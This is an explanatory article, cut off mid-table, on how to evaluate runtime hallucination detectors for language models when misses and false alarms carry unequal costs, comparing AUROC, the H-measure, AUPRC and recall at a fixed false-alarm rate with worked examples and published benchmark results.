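# Metrics for evaluating runtime hallucination detectors when misses and false alarms cost different amounts

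## What a runtime hallucination detector does and how it can err

A language model writes by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another, and some of what it writes is fluent but false. These errors are called hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes an open-source model that gave three different wrong dates when asked the same question three times, although the prompt requested an answer only if the model knew it. A runtime hallucination detector scores a model's output for hallucination, either during generation or before anyone acts on the text, and flags what is probably wrong.

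The detector can err by letting a hallucinated output through, which is a miss, or by flagging a correct one, which is a false alarm. The two errors seldom have equally serious consequences. A miss can let an invented drug dose reach a patient, while a false alarm can make a pharmacist look up a correct dose again. People disagree about how to grade a system whose errors are so unequal.

### False, or merely unsupported

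A hallucination is an output, or part of one, that is false or that lacks support in the source it should rest on. An output can meet one condition without the other. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), a document gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding, and a model answering from that document writes 1998. The answer is true but is still a hallucination, because it contradicts the document. A model can also give an answer that is supported but false, by faithfully repeating an error in its source.

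Which condition matters depends on what the system is meant to provide. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches passages and the model is supposed to answer from them, so the detector in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) tests whether the passages support the answer, without checking whether it is true. Someone who types a bare question into a chatbot wants a true answer. Researchers still disagree about what counts as a hallucination. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, would not count an out-of-date answer that matches the model's training data. Reiter, in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, objects to any yes-or-no label because some hallucinations do far more damage than others.

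In most tests of detectors, a person or a program labels each output as hallucinated or correct, and the tester compares the detector's flags with these reference labels. "Positive" means hallucinated, so a positive result is bad, as it usually is in medicine.

### Where the score comes from

One way to detect a hallucination is to ask the model the same question several times. If the model has learned the fact, its answers should agree; if it is fabricating the answer, they tend to scatter, as the three dates did. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 detectors, drew five extra answers per question for methods of this kind. One of them, SelfCheckGPT, tests whether the extra answers support or contradict the main one. Another, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning and computes −Σ p log p, where p is the weight of each group. With equal weights and natural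 logarithms, five answers that agree score 0 and five that all differ score 1.61. If the model repeats the same error every time, the score is low and the detector misses the error.

Probes instead use the model's activations, the long list of numbers that each layer produces for every token as the model processes text. A linear probe multiplies those numbers by learned weights, adds them up and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. It learns the weights from labelled examples. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and label the names, dates and citations in other models' answers. The probe then scores each token as it appears. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) includes a setting in which the probe gives its score before the model starts its answer. A company that rents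 a model through an interface usually cannot use a probe because it cannot see the model's activations.

When an answer is based on source text, a classifier can compare the two. *LettuceDetect* (2025) takes a question, the retrieved passages and the answer, and marks the parts of the answer that the passages do not support. This kind of classifier checks only whether the passages support the answer, so it is likely to miss an error that the answer copies from a passage.

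A second language model can also act as judge without being trained for the task. Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026), in *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*, prompted judge models to rate mental-health chatbot responses on a scale from 1 to 10. Other judges return a probability, which may be no more reliable than a rating. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) cites work on social-science annotation in which high confidence accompanied near-chance accuracy.

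Some claims, such as citations, can be checked against a database. *CheckIfExist* (2026) looks up each reference in three scholarly databases, CrossRef, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and returns a result within seconds. Lookup can still raise false alarms. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five such tools and found them limited by faulty extraction of references, incomplete records and gaps in the databases. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested the model GPT-5.1 with and without access to bibliographic databases in *HALLMARK*, a benchmark of citation checkers. Access raised the share of hallucinated citations that the model caught from 83.7% to 96.7%, but it also raised the share of genuine citations wrongly flagged from 41.1% to 47.8%. False alarms rose because the model tended to flag a citation as soon as one database had no match,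 although no single database is complete.

### From score to flag

A detector that produces a score flags an output when the score is at or above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold can add flags to both hallucinated and correct outputs, but it can't remove any. Hussain and colleagues tried every threshold from 2 to 9 on their ten-point scale and got the best results with 2, which flags an output on almost any suspicion. Even at that threshold, the judge model GPT-4o-mini missed 90.7% of the hallucinations in their own dataset. If a tool returns only "found" or "not found", users have no threshold to adjust.

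When the detector flags an output, the system around it may block the output, hold it for human review, show it with a warning, or have the model try again. Obeso and colleagues halted generation when any token's score passed the threshold and output an abstention such as "I don't know". At the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, as Kim and colleagues recount, the organisers ran an automated checker over the references in submitted papers and rejected papers with confirmed hallucinations. They also reported a significant false-positive rate. The harm from a false alarm therefore depends largely on what follows the flag. A mistaken warning label is a nuisance, but a mistaken flag against a named author amounts to an accusation.

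Detectors also differ in the unit they score, which can be a token, an entity (a name, a date, a citation), a claim or a whole answer. Small units show the reader where the problem is. Obeso and colleagues give an entity the highest score of any token in it because, in a phrase like "born in 2002", only the final digits may be wrong. *RAGognizer* (2026) scores a whole answer the same way, using the highest token score. The method in *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) splits an answer into self-contained claims, checks each against the retrieved text and combines the verdicts.

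Combining claim-level flags into one flag for the whole answer can raise the false alarm rate. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of correct claims, independently of one another, and an answer is flagged whenever any claim in it is, then an answer made of 20 correct claims has a 64% chance of being flagged (1 − 0.95²⁰). Scoring individual tokens avoids this problem, but locating the bad token is harder than judging the whole answer, and *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that activation probes score correspondingly lower at the token level.

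The unit also changes the base rate, the share of all outputs that are hallucinated, so readers need to know what the tester counted to interpret a detector's figures. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measures how often five models name nonexistent software packages when writing code. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of the five per package mentioned (5.02%) but the lowest per generation (2.15%). Its per-generation rate was the lowest mainly because it refused nearly a third of the prompts.

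### The four outcomes and a worked example

Comparing flags with reference labels sorts every output into one of four groups. A hallucinated output that the detector flags is a catch (a true positive), and one that it leaves alone is a miss (a false negative). A correct output that it flags is a false alarm (a false positive), and one that it leaves alone is a correct pass (a true negative). Four ratios follow from these counts:

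- Recall is the share of hallucinated outputs that the detector flags: catches ÷ (catches + misses).
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of correct outputs that it flags: false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct passes).
- Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged outputs that are hallucinated: catches ÷ (catches + false alarms).
- The base rate, or prevalence, is (catches + misses) ÷ all outputs.

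A detector's recall and FPR at a given threshold make up its operating point. Recall is measured only on hallucinated outputs and FPR only on the rest, so neither changes merely because hallucinations become rarer. Precision falls, because the detector catches fewer hallucinations but raises no fewer false alarms.

In an invented example, a system produces 10,000 answers, of which 9,800 are correct and 200 are false, a base rate of 2%. Detector A flags few answers, while Detector B flags many.

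| | Detector A | Detector B | Flagging nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0 |
| FPR | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Catches | 100 | 180 | 0 |
| Misses | 100 | 20 | 200 |
| False alarms | 490 | 1,470 | 0 |
| Correct passes | 9,310 | 8,330 | 9,800 |
| Precision | 16.9% | 10.9% | undefined |
| Accuracy | 94.1% | 85.1% | 98.0% |

The numbers are invented but plausible. Kim and colleagues had language models check citations without any tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a recall of 0.476 at an FPR of 0.050 in a May 2026 run, and Claude Opus 4.7 had a recall of 0.906 at an FPR of 0.154 in a September run. Well over half of the records in their benchmark are hallucinated, but they treat 2% as a realistic base rate for citations submitted to a conference. Hussain and colleagues counted 87 hallucinations in 4,418 chatbot responses, or 1.97%, using labels from clinicians, patients, carers and others.

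### Why accuracy will not do

Accuracy is the share of all outputs that the detector classifies correctly. In the example, A is more accurate than B, but a detector that never flags anything is more accurate than both.

Accuracy counts misses and false alarms equally. Flagging nothing makes 200 errors, all of them misses. Each catch by a real detector removes one of those errors, and each false alarm adds one, so the detector improves accuracy only if its catches outnumber its false alarms, meaning its precision exceeds one half. At B's recall of 0.90, that would require fewer than 180 false alarms among 9,800 correct answers, an FPR below 1.84%. The lowest FPR in the main results of Kim and colleagues was 3.7%, from a system built on a tool they had developed alongside the benchmark. If a miss and a false alarm were equally harmful, switching off both A and B would be the right decision,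 but hardly anyone who installs a detector believes they are.

Published results show the same problem. On the counselling data of Hussain and colleagues, the detector SAC3 had an accuracy of 0.90 but a recall of zero, because it classified every response as correct. That accuracy implies that about a tenth of the responses in the test were hallucinated, compared with 2% in the full dataset. Among the judge models, OpenAI's o3 had higher accuracy than GPT-5 (0.943 versus 0.936) but caught fewer of the hallucinations (7.6% versus 15.4%).

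B stops 80 more false answers than A but also flags 980 more correct ones, and there are four main ways to weigh that difference without using accuracy. The first, used by Li and colleagues, is to measure ranking quality, or how often a hallucinated output scores higher than a correct one, whatever threshold a user later picks. The second is to fix the false-alarm rate (FPR) at a tolerable level and compare recall, as Obeso and colleagues do at an FPR of 10%. The third is to compare expected cost, weighting the two errors by the cost ratio (the cost of one miss divided by the cost of one false alarm) and choosing the detector with the lower total. The fourth is abstention, in which the system withholds answers that score too high and is judged by how many questions it still answers and how many of those answers are right.

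## The case for judging detectors by how well they rank outputs

If a detector reliably gives hallucinated outputs higher scores than correct ones, its users can choose the threshold later. AUROC measures this reliability as the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated output scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, counting a tie as half. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and ranking every hallucinated output above every correct one gives 1.

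### Counting pairs

Suppose two detectors, C and D, score the same six outputs, three hallucinated and three correct. The table lists the outputs from highest score to lowest.

| | Highest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector C | hallucinated | hallucinated | correct | correct | correct | hallucinated |
| Detector D | correct | hallucinated | hallucinated | hallucinated | correct | correct |

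Three hallucinated and three correct outputs form nine pairs of one hallucinated and one correct output. With C, two hallucinated outputs outrank all three correct ones and the third outranks none, so C orders six of the nine pairs correctly and has an AUROC of 0.67. With D, each hallucinated output outranks two correct ones, so D also orders six pairs correctly and has the same AUROC.

AUROC stands for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against FPR. As the threshold falls, the curve rises by a third for each hallucinated output the threshold passes and moves right by a third for each correct one. Each move to the right adds a strip to the area, with a height equal to the share of hallucinated outputs that outrank that correct output. C's three strips are each 2/3 high, and D's have heights of 0, 1 and 1. Adding up the strips is therefore another way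 of counting the pairs, and AUROC is also the average recall over all false-positive rates.

The base rate doesn't affect AUROC. If each correct output appeared 49 times, only 2% of the outputs would be hallucinated, but every pair would also appear 49 times, so both detectors would still have an AUROC of 0.67. The scale of the scores doesn't affect it either, because only their order matters. A tester can therefore compare semantic entropy with a probe even though their scores have different ranges.

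### Why benchmarks use it

AUROC's best-known critic, Hand (2009), acknowledges its advantages in *Measuring classifier performance*. He notes that it is a single number and requires no choices from the user, so different researchers get the same result from the same data. That suits people who build benchmarks, because they don't know whether a detector will check drug doses or trivia answers and so can't say how serious its errors will be.

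AUROC is the primary metric in several benchmarks from 2026. Li and colleagues use it across 17 datasets, and *HalluScan* (2026) puts it first among six metrics. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) tests nine methods on models that answer questions about medical images. It gives priority to AUROC because AUROC needs no threshold and is less sensitive to the base rate than the main alternative. AUROC is also common outside hallucination research. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. AUROC was the most common metric at the health conference and second to accuracy at the other two.

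AUROC's insensitivity to the base rate matters most when a tester compares settings where models hallucinate at very different rates. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) asked models in five languages for the capitals of places. Mistral-7B answered 69% of the questions correctly in English but only about 14% in Urdu, so the base rate rose from 31% to about 86%. The AUROC of a detector that reads the model's activations was 0.82 in English and about 0.71 in Urdu. Since a higher base rate alone does not lower AUROC, the drop suggests that hallucinations were somewhat harder to pick out in Urdu.

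### Equal areas, unequal detectors

C and D have the same AUROC, but most users would prefer one to the other. If no false alarms are acceptable, C catches two of the three hallucinated outputs and D catches none. If one false alarm is acceptable, D catches all three and C still catches two. Their curves cross, and the crossing point can't be determined from the areas under them.

Hand expects curves to cross often, because people usually compare detectors that perform about equally well. He cites a 1998 comparison in which one classifier beat its rivals at every threshold on only one of ten datasets.

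Obeso and colleagues report both AUROC and recall at an FPR of 10%, so their results show how far the two can diverge for hallucination detectors. They started with LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that ask for long factual answers, and wrote ten times as many new prompts, including requests for biographies, citations and accounts of court cases. They trained probes for two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, on about 25,000 labelled samples written by five models. They tested the probes on new LongFact answers, short trivia answers (TriviaQA), medical answers (HealthBench) and mathematical solutions (MATH). The training data included no HealthBench or MATH samples.

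The test compared semantic entropy and a linear probe with perplexity, entropy and a LoRA probe. Perplexity measures how improbable the model's own words were under the probabilities it assigned, and entropy measures how evenly it spread its probability over possible next tokens. The LoRA probe is a linear probe that also trains small additions to the model's weights, which can alter what the model writes. The table gives AUROC, then recall at an FPR of 10%, for Llama-3.3-70B.

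| | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.706 / 0.301 | 0.645 / 0.236 | 0.812 / 0.505 | 0.780 / 0.430 |
| Entropy | 0.712 / 0.303 | 0.647 / 0.238 | 0.842 / 0.552 | 0.689 / 0.318 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.714 / 0.392 | 0.604 / 0.258 | 0.810 / 0.553 | 0.793 / 0.398 |
| Linear probe | 0.867 / 0.645 | 0.873 / 0.648 | 0.948 / 0.859 | 0.864 / 0.688 |
| LoRA probe | 0.905 / 0.723 | 0.906 / 0.712 | 0.983 / 0.949 | 0.875 / 0.648 |

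On LongFact, perplexity and semantic entropy have nearly the same AUROC, but at the same false-alarm rate, semantic entropy detects about 90 more of every 1,000 hallucinated entities. On MATH, the LoRA probe has a higher AUROC than the linear probe but lower recall. On HealthBench, semantic entropy has the lowest AUROC of the five methods but higher recall than perplexity and entropy.

A high AUROC guarantees little about a detector's recall at any one false positive rate (FPR). Recall at FPRs above 10% can contribute at most 0.9 to the area, so an AUROC of 0.905 requires a recall of only about 0.05 at an FPR of 10%, though recall there could be as high as 1. The LoRA probe's actual recall on LongFact was 0.72. Obeso and colleagues consider recall of around 0.7 on long answers too low for high-stakes use, although the AUROC is above 0.9.

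Errors in the reference labels also affect all these figures. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84% of them. When Obeso and colleagues planted errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, their labelling system found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unchanged entities. A difference of 0.01 between two probes is hard to interpret with labels of that quality.

Partial AUROC is meant to keep the averaging but drop the irrelevant part of the curve. The tester measures the area only over a chosen range, such as false-positive rates from 0 to 10%, and usually divides it by the width of the range so that a perfect detector scores 1. The result is the average recall within that range. It counts only the pairs that match a hallucinated output with one of the highest-scoring correct outputs. For false-positive rates up to one third, C has a partial AUROC of 0.67 and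 D has one of 0, although both have the same AUROC.

Choosing the range requires deciding roughly how many false alarms are tolerable, and AUROC was appealing because it didn't require that decision. The estimate also uses less data, since a range of 0 to 10% includes only the 100 highest-scoring of 1,000 correct outputs. Flores and colleagues add that attempts to measure parts of the curve have not produced a clear interpretation in terms of decisions and their costs.

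### Hand's objection

Crossing curves were already a familiar problem when Hand wrote. His own objection is that AUROC amounts to an average over cost ratios, and each detector's scores determine which ratios are included.

Suppose a user knows the cost ratio and wants the threshold with the lowest total cost. Lowering the threshold to flag one more group of outputs, all with nearly the same score, adds one false alarm for each correct output in the group and avoids one miss for each hallucinated output. If the group has nine correct outputs for every hallucinated one, lowering the threshold reduces the total cost only when a miss costs more than nine false alarms. Each threshold is therefore the best choice at one cost ratio, provided that higher scores always mean a higher share of hallucinations.

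A user who doesn't know the cost ratio could work out the lowest achievable cost at each plausible ratio and take a weighted average. Hand proved that AUROC is equivalent to such an average, with each threshold weighted by the share of outputs that score there. If π is the base rate and the costs of one miss and one false alarm add up to 2, the average cost per output is 4π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC).

An invented example shows where the weights come from. Of 1,000 outputs, 300 are hallucinated. Detector E gives half the outputs a low score and half a high score, and 10% of the low-scoring outputs and 50% of the high-scoring ones are hallucinated. For each hallucinated output, there are nine correct ones in the low-scoring group and one in the high-scoring group, so E's AUROC of 0.74 reflects its average cost at cost ratios of 9 and 1. Detector F also splits the outputs in half, but its groups are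 20% and 40% hallucinated, so its AUROC of 0.62 reflects its average cost at ratios of 4 and 1.5. The formula gives average costs of 0.22 for E and 0.32 for F, but these averages use different assumptions about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

Hand calls this nonsensical, because the harm done by a missed error depends on the problem, not the detector. A wrong drug dose does the same damage whichever detector missed it. He compares the practice to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the heights.

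Hand's remedy, the H-measure, averages each detector's lowest achievable cost over a distribution of cost ratios, using the same distribution for every detector. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021) present this as a way to account for the context without committing to an exact cost ratio. Hand gives three examples in which AUROC and the H-measure are inconsistent, so a classifier can look better by one and worse by the other.

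Someone still has to choose the distribution of costs. Hand recommends that researchers use their own if they have a view, and also report results under a standard one. His original standard uses c, a miss's share of the combined cost of one miss and one false alarm, and gives each value of c a weight of 6c(1 − c), a Beta(2,2) distribution. Half of the weight falls on cases where a false alarm costs more than a miss, and only 2.8% on cases where a miss costs more than nine times as much as a false alarm. The resulting average treats all detectors alike, but a hospital that fears misses far more than false alarms would learn little from it. *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) rejects Hand's assumptions about the distribution as arbitrary and reports that defenders of AUROC similarly object to guessing a distribution of costs.

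The H-measure has practical drawbacks too. It depends on the base rate, so it lacks one of AUROC's main advantages. *Maintaining AUC and H-measure over time* (2021) explains that the calculation starts by replacing the detector's curve with its convex hull, the outline a string would make if stretched over the top of the curve. This overstates the performance of a detector whose curve has dents. In one published example with 12 outputs, the hull raises the area under the curve from 0.75 to 0.84.

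### When hallucinated tokens are rare

Another complaint about AUROC is that it can be high even when most flags are wrong. If 100 of 10,000 tokens are hallucinated and a detector catches 80 of them, raising its FPR from 1% to 2% increases the false alarms from 99 to 198 and lowers precision from 45% to 29%. On the ROC plot, this change moves the detector's point right by only 0.01.

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, responds much more strongly to such a change. It averages precision as the threshold falls and recall rises. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) consider AUPRC more informative than AUROC for their task because few tokens in a response are hallucinated. They trained small models to score each token in mathematical solutions written by GPT-4o-mini, and took their reference labels from GPT-5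 and o3. They compared their largest detector, TokenHD-8B, with four general models prompted to quote any erroneous passages. The table gives AUROC, then AUPRC, for four sets of mathematics problems.

| | Math-500 | Olympiad | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenHD-8B | 0.888 / 0.754 | 0.900 / 0.776 | 0.874 / 0.736 | 0.895 / 0.801 |
| o4-mini | 0.849 / 0.691 | 0.829 / 0.642 | 0.788 / 0.591 | 0.823 / 0.609 |
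| GPT-4.1 | 0.704 / 0.427 | 0.759 / 0.488 | 0.721 / 0.443 | 0.754 / 0.499 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.736 / 0.555 | 0.728 / 0.529 | 0.690 / 0.492 | 0.708 / 0.521 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 0.685 / 0.503 | 0.670 / 0.470 | 0.648 / 0.456 | 0.644 / 0.466 |

GPT-4.1 has a higher AUROC than QwQ-32B on three of the four sets, but a lower AUPRC on all four. The four general models only mark a token as wrong or leave it unmarked, so each has a single operating point and its AUROC is (1 + recall − FPR) ÷ 2. This reversal would occur if GPT-4.1 marked longer passages, catching more of the wrong tokens but also flagging many correct ones.

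TokenHD-8B has the highest AUROC throughout, partly because it gives every token a graded score, which Min and colleagues regard as a real advantage rather than an unfair comparison. But when they applied a threshold of 0.5 to every model, o4-mini beat TokenHD-8B on all four sets by their primary metric, F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), despite ranking tokens less well. On Math-500, o4-mini scored 71.4 out of 100 and TokenHD-8B scored 64.6. o4-mini also wrongly flagged a smaller share of tokens in solutions without errors. A different threshold might help TokenHD-8B, and the F1 figures average over responses while the AUROC figures pool all tokens.

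AUPRC has a serious limitation of its own, because its value for random scores is roughly the base rate. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* reports that a method called RadFlag had an AUROC of only 0.37 on the outputs of the model MedGemma-4B, so it usually scored correct outputs above hallucinated ones. Its AUPRC was still 0.73 because 76.5% of the outputs were hallucinated, and random scores would have done slightly better. On the model Lingshu-32B, where the base rate was 44.1%, RadFlag had a higher AUROC (0.45) but a lower AUPRC (0.39).

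AUPRC is therefore suitable for ranking detectors on one dataset, but not for comparing results from datasets with different base rates or predicting performance in use at a different base rate. Min and colleagues calculated both areas only on solutions that contained errors. Including correct solutions would have added many correct tokens and no hallucinated ones, and any flags on those tokens would have lowered precision.

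### Ranking as a first screen

AUROC is easiest to defend when it is read only as the probability that a detector will score a random hallucinated output above a random correct one. Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, point out that this probability means the same thing for every detector. Hand's objection applies only when people use AUROC to summarise how well a detector will perform across thresholds.

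Flach and colleagues also dispute Hand's premise that users always find the best threshold for their costs, since the best threshold on one dataset may not be best on the next. They assume instead that the user sets the threshold to the score of a randomly chosen output, and that every division of cost between the two errors is equally likely. Expected cost then falls linearly as AUROC rises, and the distribution of costs is the same for all detectors. However, if hallucinated and correct outputs carry equal weight overall, a perfect ranking still has an expected cost of 0.25, compared with 0.75 for the worst ranking, because random thresholds often fail to separate the two groups even when the ranking does. Nobody sets thresholds at random, so the result shows that AUROC is coherent but not that it measures what a user needs.

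A pure ranking has a more realistic use. Flores and colleagues recommend AUROC when people can act on only a limited number of cases and don't know the limit in advance, as when an editor checks the most suspicious answers first and continues until the end of the day. Hand's objection leaves room for this use, because *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) applies the charge of incoherence only where the decision about an item depends on nothing but its own score and the threshold. Many runtime detectors do make decisions that way, however. A probe that halts generation must act on a token before its score can be compared with the rest of the day's output. For separate decisions with uncertain costs, Flores and colleagues prefer proper scoring rules, which evaluate the probabilities a detector assigns.

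When AUROC is used as a first screen, it also needs checks against flawed test data. If hallucinated answers in a benchmark happen to differ from correct ones in wording, a detector can rank them well from the wording alone. *PARALLAX* (2026) therefore applies three checks to every AUROC above 0.85. It resamples the test set and treats the result as doubtful if the lower end of the 95% interval is below 0.80. It shuffles the labels, which should bring AUROC down to about 0.5. It also compares the method with a baseline that uses only text similarity, and treats a difference of less than 0.05 as a sign that the method may add nothing.

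We can use the results of Obeso and colleagues to roughly test how well the screen works. Their five methods, four datasets and two models give 80 comparisons between two methods on the same data. In 47 of these, the AUROCs differ by more than 0.05, and the method with the higher AUROC always has the higher recall at an FPR of 10%. In the other 33, the two measures rank the methods differently seven times, although in two of those cases the recalls differ by less than 0.001. On this evidence, a tester could safely discard perplexity in favour of a probe for long medical answers, where perplexity has an AUROC of 0.65 and the probes have at least 0.87, but AUROC would be a poor way to choose between the two probes on MATH.

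## The case for judging detectors at a fixed false-alarm rate

A working detector runs at one threshold, so its performance at other thresholds doesn't affect its users. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use, such as those that would flag half of all correct answers. Evaluators can instead choose an FPR that users can tolerate and compare how many hallucinations each detector catches without exceeding it.

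### Recall within a limit

To measure recall at an FPR of 5%, a tester sets the threshold so that 5% of correct outputs score at or above it, then calculates the share of hallucinated outputs that do. *HALLUGUARD* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports recall at FPR limits of 5% and 10%, and its results show that the choice of limit can change which detector ranks higher. The paper's detector, HalluGuard, computes its score from the activations behind ten sampled answers. It was tested on RAGTruth, a set of tasks that models complete from supplied text. When OPT-6.7B wrote the answers, HalluGuard caught 73.5% of the hallucinations at an FPR of 10%, and another detector, Inside, caught 70.3%. At an FPR of 5%, Inside was slightly ahead, with 60.4% to HalluGuard's 59.1%.

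A one-point lead would mean little even in a clean dataset, and this paper gives two inconsistent sets of results for HalluGuard on RAGTruth. For three of the five models, recall differs between the two sets by up to ten percentage points. The OPT-6.7B figures are the same in both.

The reverse measure fixes recall at 95% and reports the resulting FPR. It suits users who can accept very few misses and want to know how many false alarms to expect. Papers usually call it FPR95, but the abbreviation has two meanings. If correct answers are the positive class, FPR95 is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector passes when it passes 95% of correct ones. This is the miss rate at a 5% false-alarm rate, so subtracting it from 1 gives recall at that rate.

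*D2HScore* (Ding, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) appears to use FPR95 in this second sense. On TheoremQA, a set of questions about scientific theorems, several detectors rank Llama2-7B's answers almost at random and have an AUPRC of about 0.13. When rankings are near random, AUPRC roughly equals the share of positives. For a small model on hard questions, 13% is a believable share of correct answers but not of wrong ones, so the positives are probably the correct answers.

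Read this way, the D2HScore paper's results give another reason not to rely on AUROC. The paper compares eight detectors, including D2HScore itself, which measures how widely a model's activations spread within a layer and how far they shift between layers. On Llama3.1-8B's answers to MMLU, a multi-subject exam, D2HScore had an AUROC of 0.697 and an energy score computed from the model's raw outputs had 0.700. But with false alarms limited to 5%, D2HScore caught 29% of the hallucinations and the energy score caught 19%. In five of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, the detector with the best AUROC did not have the best FPR95.

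### Setting the threshold

The tester must set the threshold on data that is not used to report results. Otherwise the detector will meet its false-alarm limit simply because the threshold was chosen to fit that data. Zeng and colleagues set theirs on a separate validation set, with target false-alarm rates such as 1%, 5% or 10%. Setting the threshold requires only correct outputs, which the tester scores and sorts from highest score to lowest. With 1,000 outputs and a limit of 5%, the threshold goes at the 50th score.

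The limit will hold only approximately on new outputs, even if they come from the same source. If the threshold is set on 1,000 correct outputs, the true FPR could be between about 3.7% and 6.4% by chance alone. With 100 correct outputs and the threshold at the fifth score, the range is about 1.6% to 10%. An operator who has promised to stay below 5% should therefore aim lower, and setting a 1% limit with any confidence requires thousands of correct outputs.

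Designers can often create a threshold for a detector that has no score to adjust. Kim and colleagues searched three databases for each reference's title and varied how many databases had to lack the title before they flagged the reference. Flagging a reference when at least one database lacked its title gave a recall of 0.835 and an FPR of 0.729. Requiring at least two gave 0.417 and 0.201, and requiring all three gave 0.251 and 0.049. Only the strictest rule meets a 5% limit on FPR, and it misses about three quarters of the hallucinated references, largely because many of them attach wrong details to a real title.

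Language models that return a verdict are harder to hold at a fixed false-alarm rate. On a sample of 150 references, Kim and colleagues found that rewording the prompt changed a model's FPR by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models' ranking barely changed, so the wording seems to act as a crude threshold that nobody set deliberately.

### From the false-alarm rate to precision

People who act on flags experience precision, and they can work it out from recall, FPR and the base rate. Call these r, f and π. Out of N outputs, πN are hallucinated and the detector catches rπN of them. The other (1 − π)N are correct and it wrongly flags f(1 − π)N of them. So

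precision = rπ ÷ (rπ + f(1 − π)).

Dividing catches by false alarms makes the structure easier to see:

catches per false alarm = (r ÷ f) × (π ÷ (1 − π)).

The second factor depends only on the outputs, so when detectors score the same outputs, their order by precision depends only on the ratio of recall to FPR. In the worked example, this ratio is 10 for Detector A (0.50 ÷ 0.05) and 6 for Detector B (0.90 ÷ 0.15), so A's flags are more often right at any base rate. The difference matters more when hallucinations are rare. When half of all outputs are hallucinated, precision is 91% for A and 86% for B, and users might hardly notice. At a base rate of 2%, precision falls to 16.9% for A and 10.9% for B, or about five false alarms per catch for A and eight for B.

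If two detectors have the same FPR, the one with higher recall must also have higher precision. This is a strong argument for comparing them at a common FPR limit. The formula also shows how strict that limit needs to be. With an FPR of 10% and a base rate of 2%, a detector that caught every hallucination would still have a precision of only 16.9%. Cutting the FPR to 1% would raise the maximum precision to 67%.

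However, a detector can have a high ratio and still catch few hallucinations. One that flagged 1% of hallucinated outputs and 0.05% of correct ones would have a ratio of 20, twice A's, but would miss 198 of the 200 false answers in the example.

Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HALMES*, chose between versions of their detector without setting a limit on the false-positive rate (FPR). The detector tracks where a vision-language model's attention falls as it describes an image, and triggers a correction when the model seems likely to name an object that isn't there. The version they adopted for Qwen3VL-8B had a recall of 0.864 and an FPR of 0.129, a recall-to-FPR ratio of 6.7. A version that used fewer of the model's layers had a recall of 0.769 and an FPR of 0.107, a ratio of 7.2, so its flags would have been right more often. Their preference for higher recall is easier to justify when a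 flag triggers an automatic correction than when a person must respond to it, although they also found that needless corrections can damage accurate descriptions.

### Citation checkers in HALLMARK

HALLMARK, Kim and colleagues' benchmark of citation checkers, applies the precision formula to tools that conferences might deploy. It contains 2,526 references, of which 1,036 are genuine. Most of the genuine ones come from a computer-science bibliography and describe papers from five machine-learning and computer-vision conferences between 2021 and 2023. For the hallucinated ones, Kim and colleagues altered genuine records, had language models invent papers, wrote some references by hand and collected 108 real hallucinations. They know how most of the references came about, so the labels rarely depend on a judge's opinion.

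The hallucinated references fall into 14 types, grouped into three levels of difficulty by how much work a human would need to check them. An identifier that leads nowhere is easy to catch, real authors attached to an invented title are harder, and a title that differs from a real one by a word or two is among the hardest. Each type has roughly the same number of references, so overall recall reflects an even mix rather than the mix a conference would receive. Almost every model did worst on near-miss titles and swapped author lists, which take exact knowledge of the real paper to detect.

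Thirteen verifiers judged a set of 1,119 references, a little over half of them hallucinated. Twelve were language models working from memory, and one only checked whether a reference's DOI, its permanent identifier, resolves. The table orders them by precision at a base rate of 2%. The two Claude models ran in September 2026 and the others in May. The figures exclude references on which a model gave no definite verdict, at most about 3%. Kim and colleagues list precision for ten of the verifiers, and precision for Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL-235B is calculated with the formula.

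| Verifier | Recall | FPR | Recall ÷ FPR | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.476 | 0.050 | 9.5 | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.906 | 0.154 | 5.9 | 10.7% |
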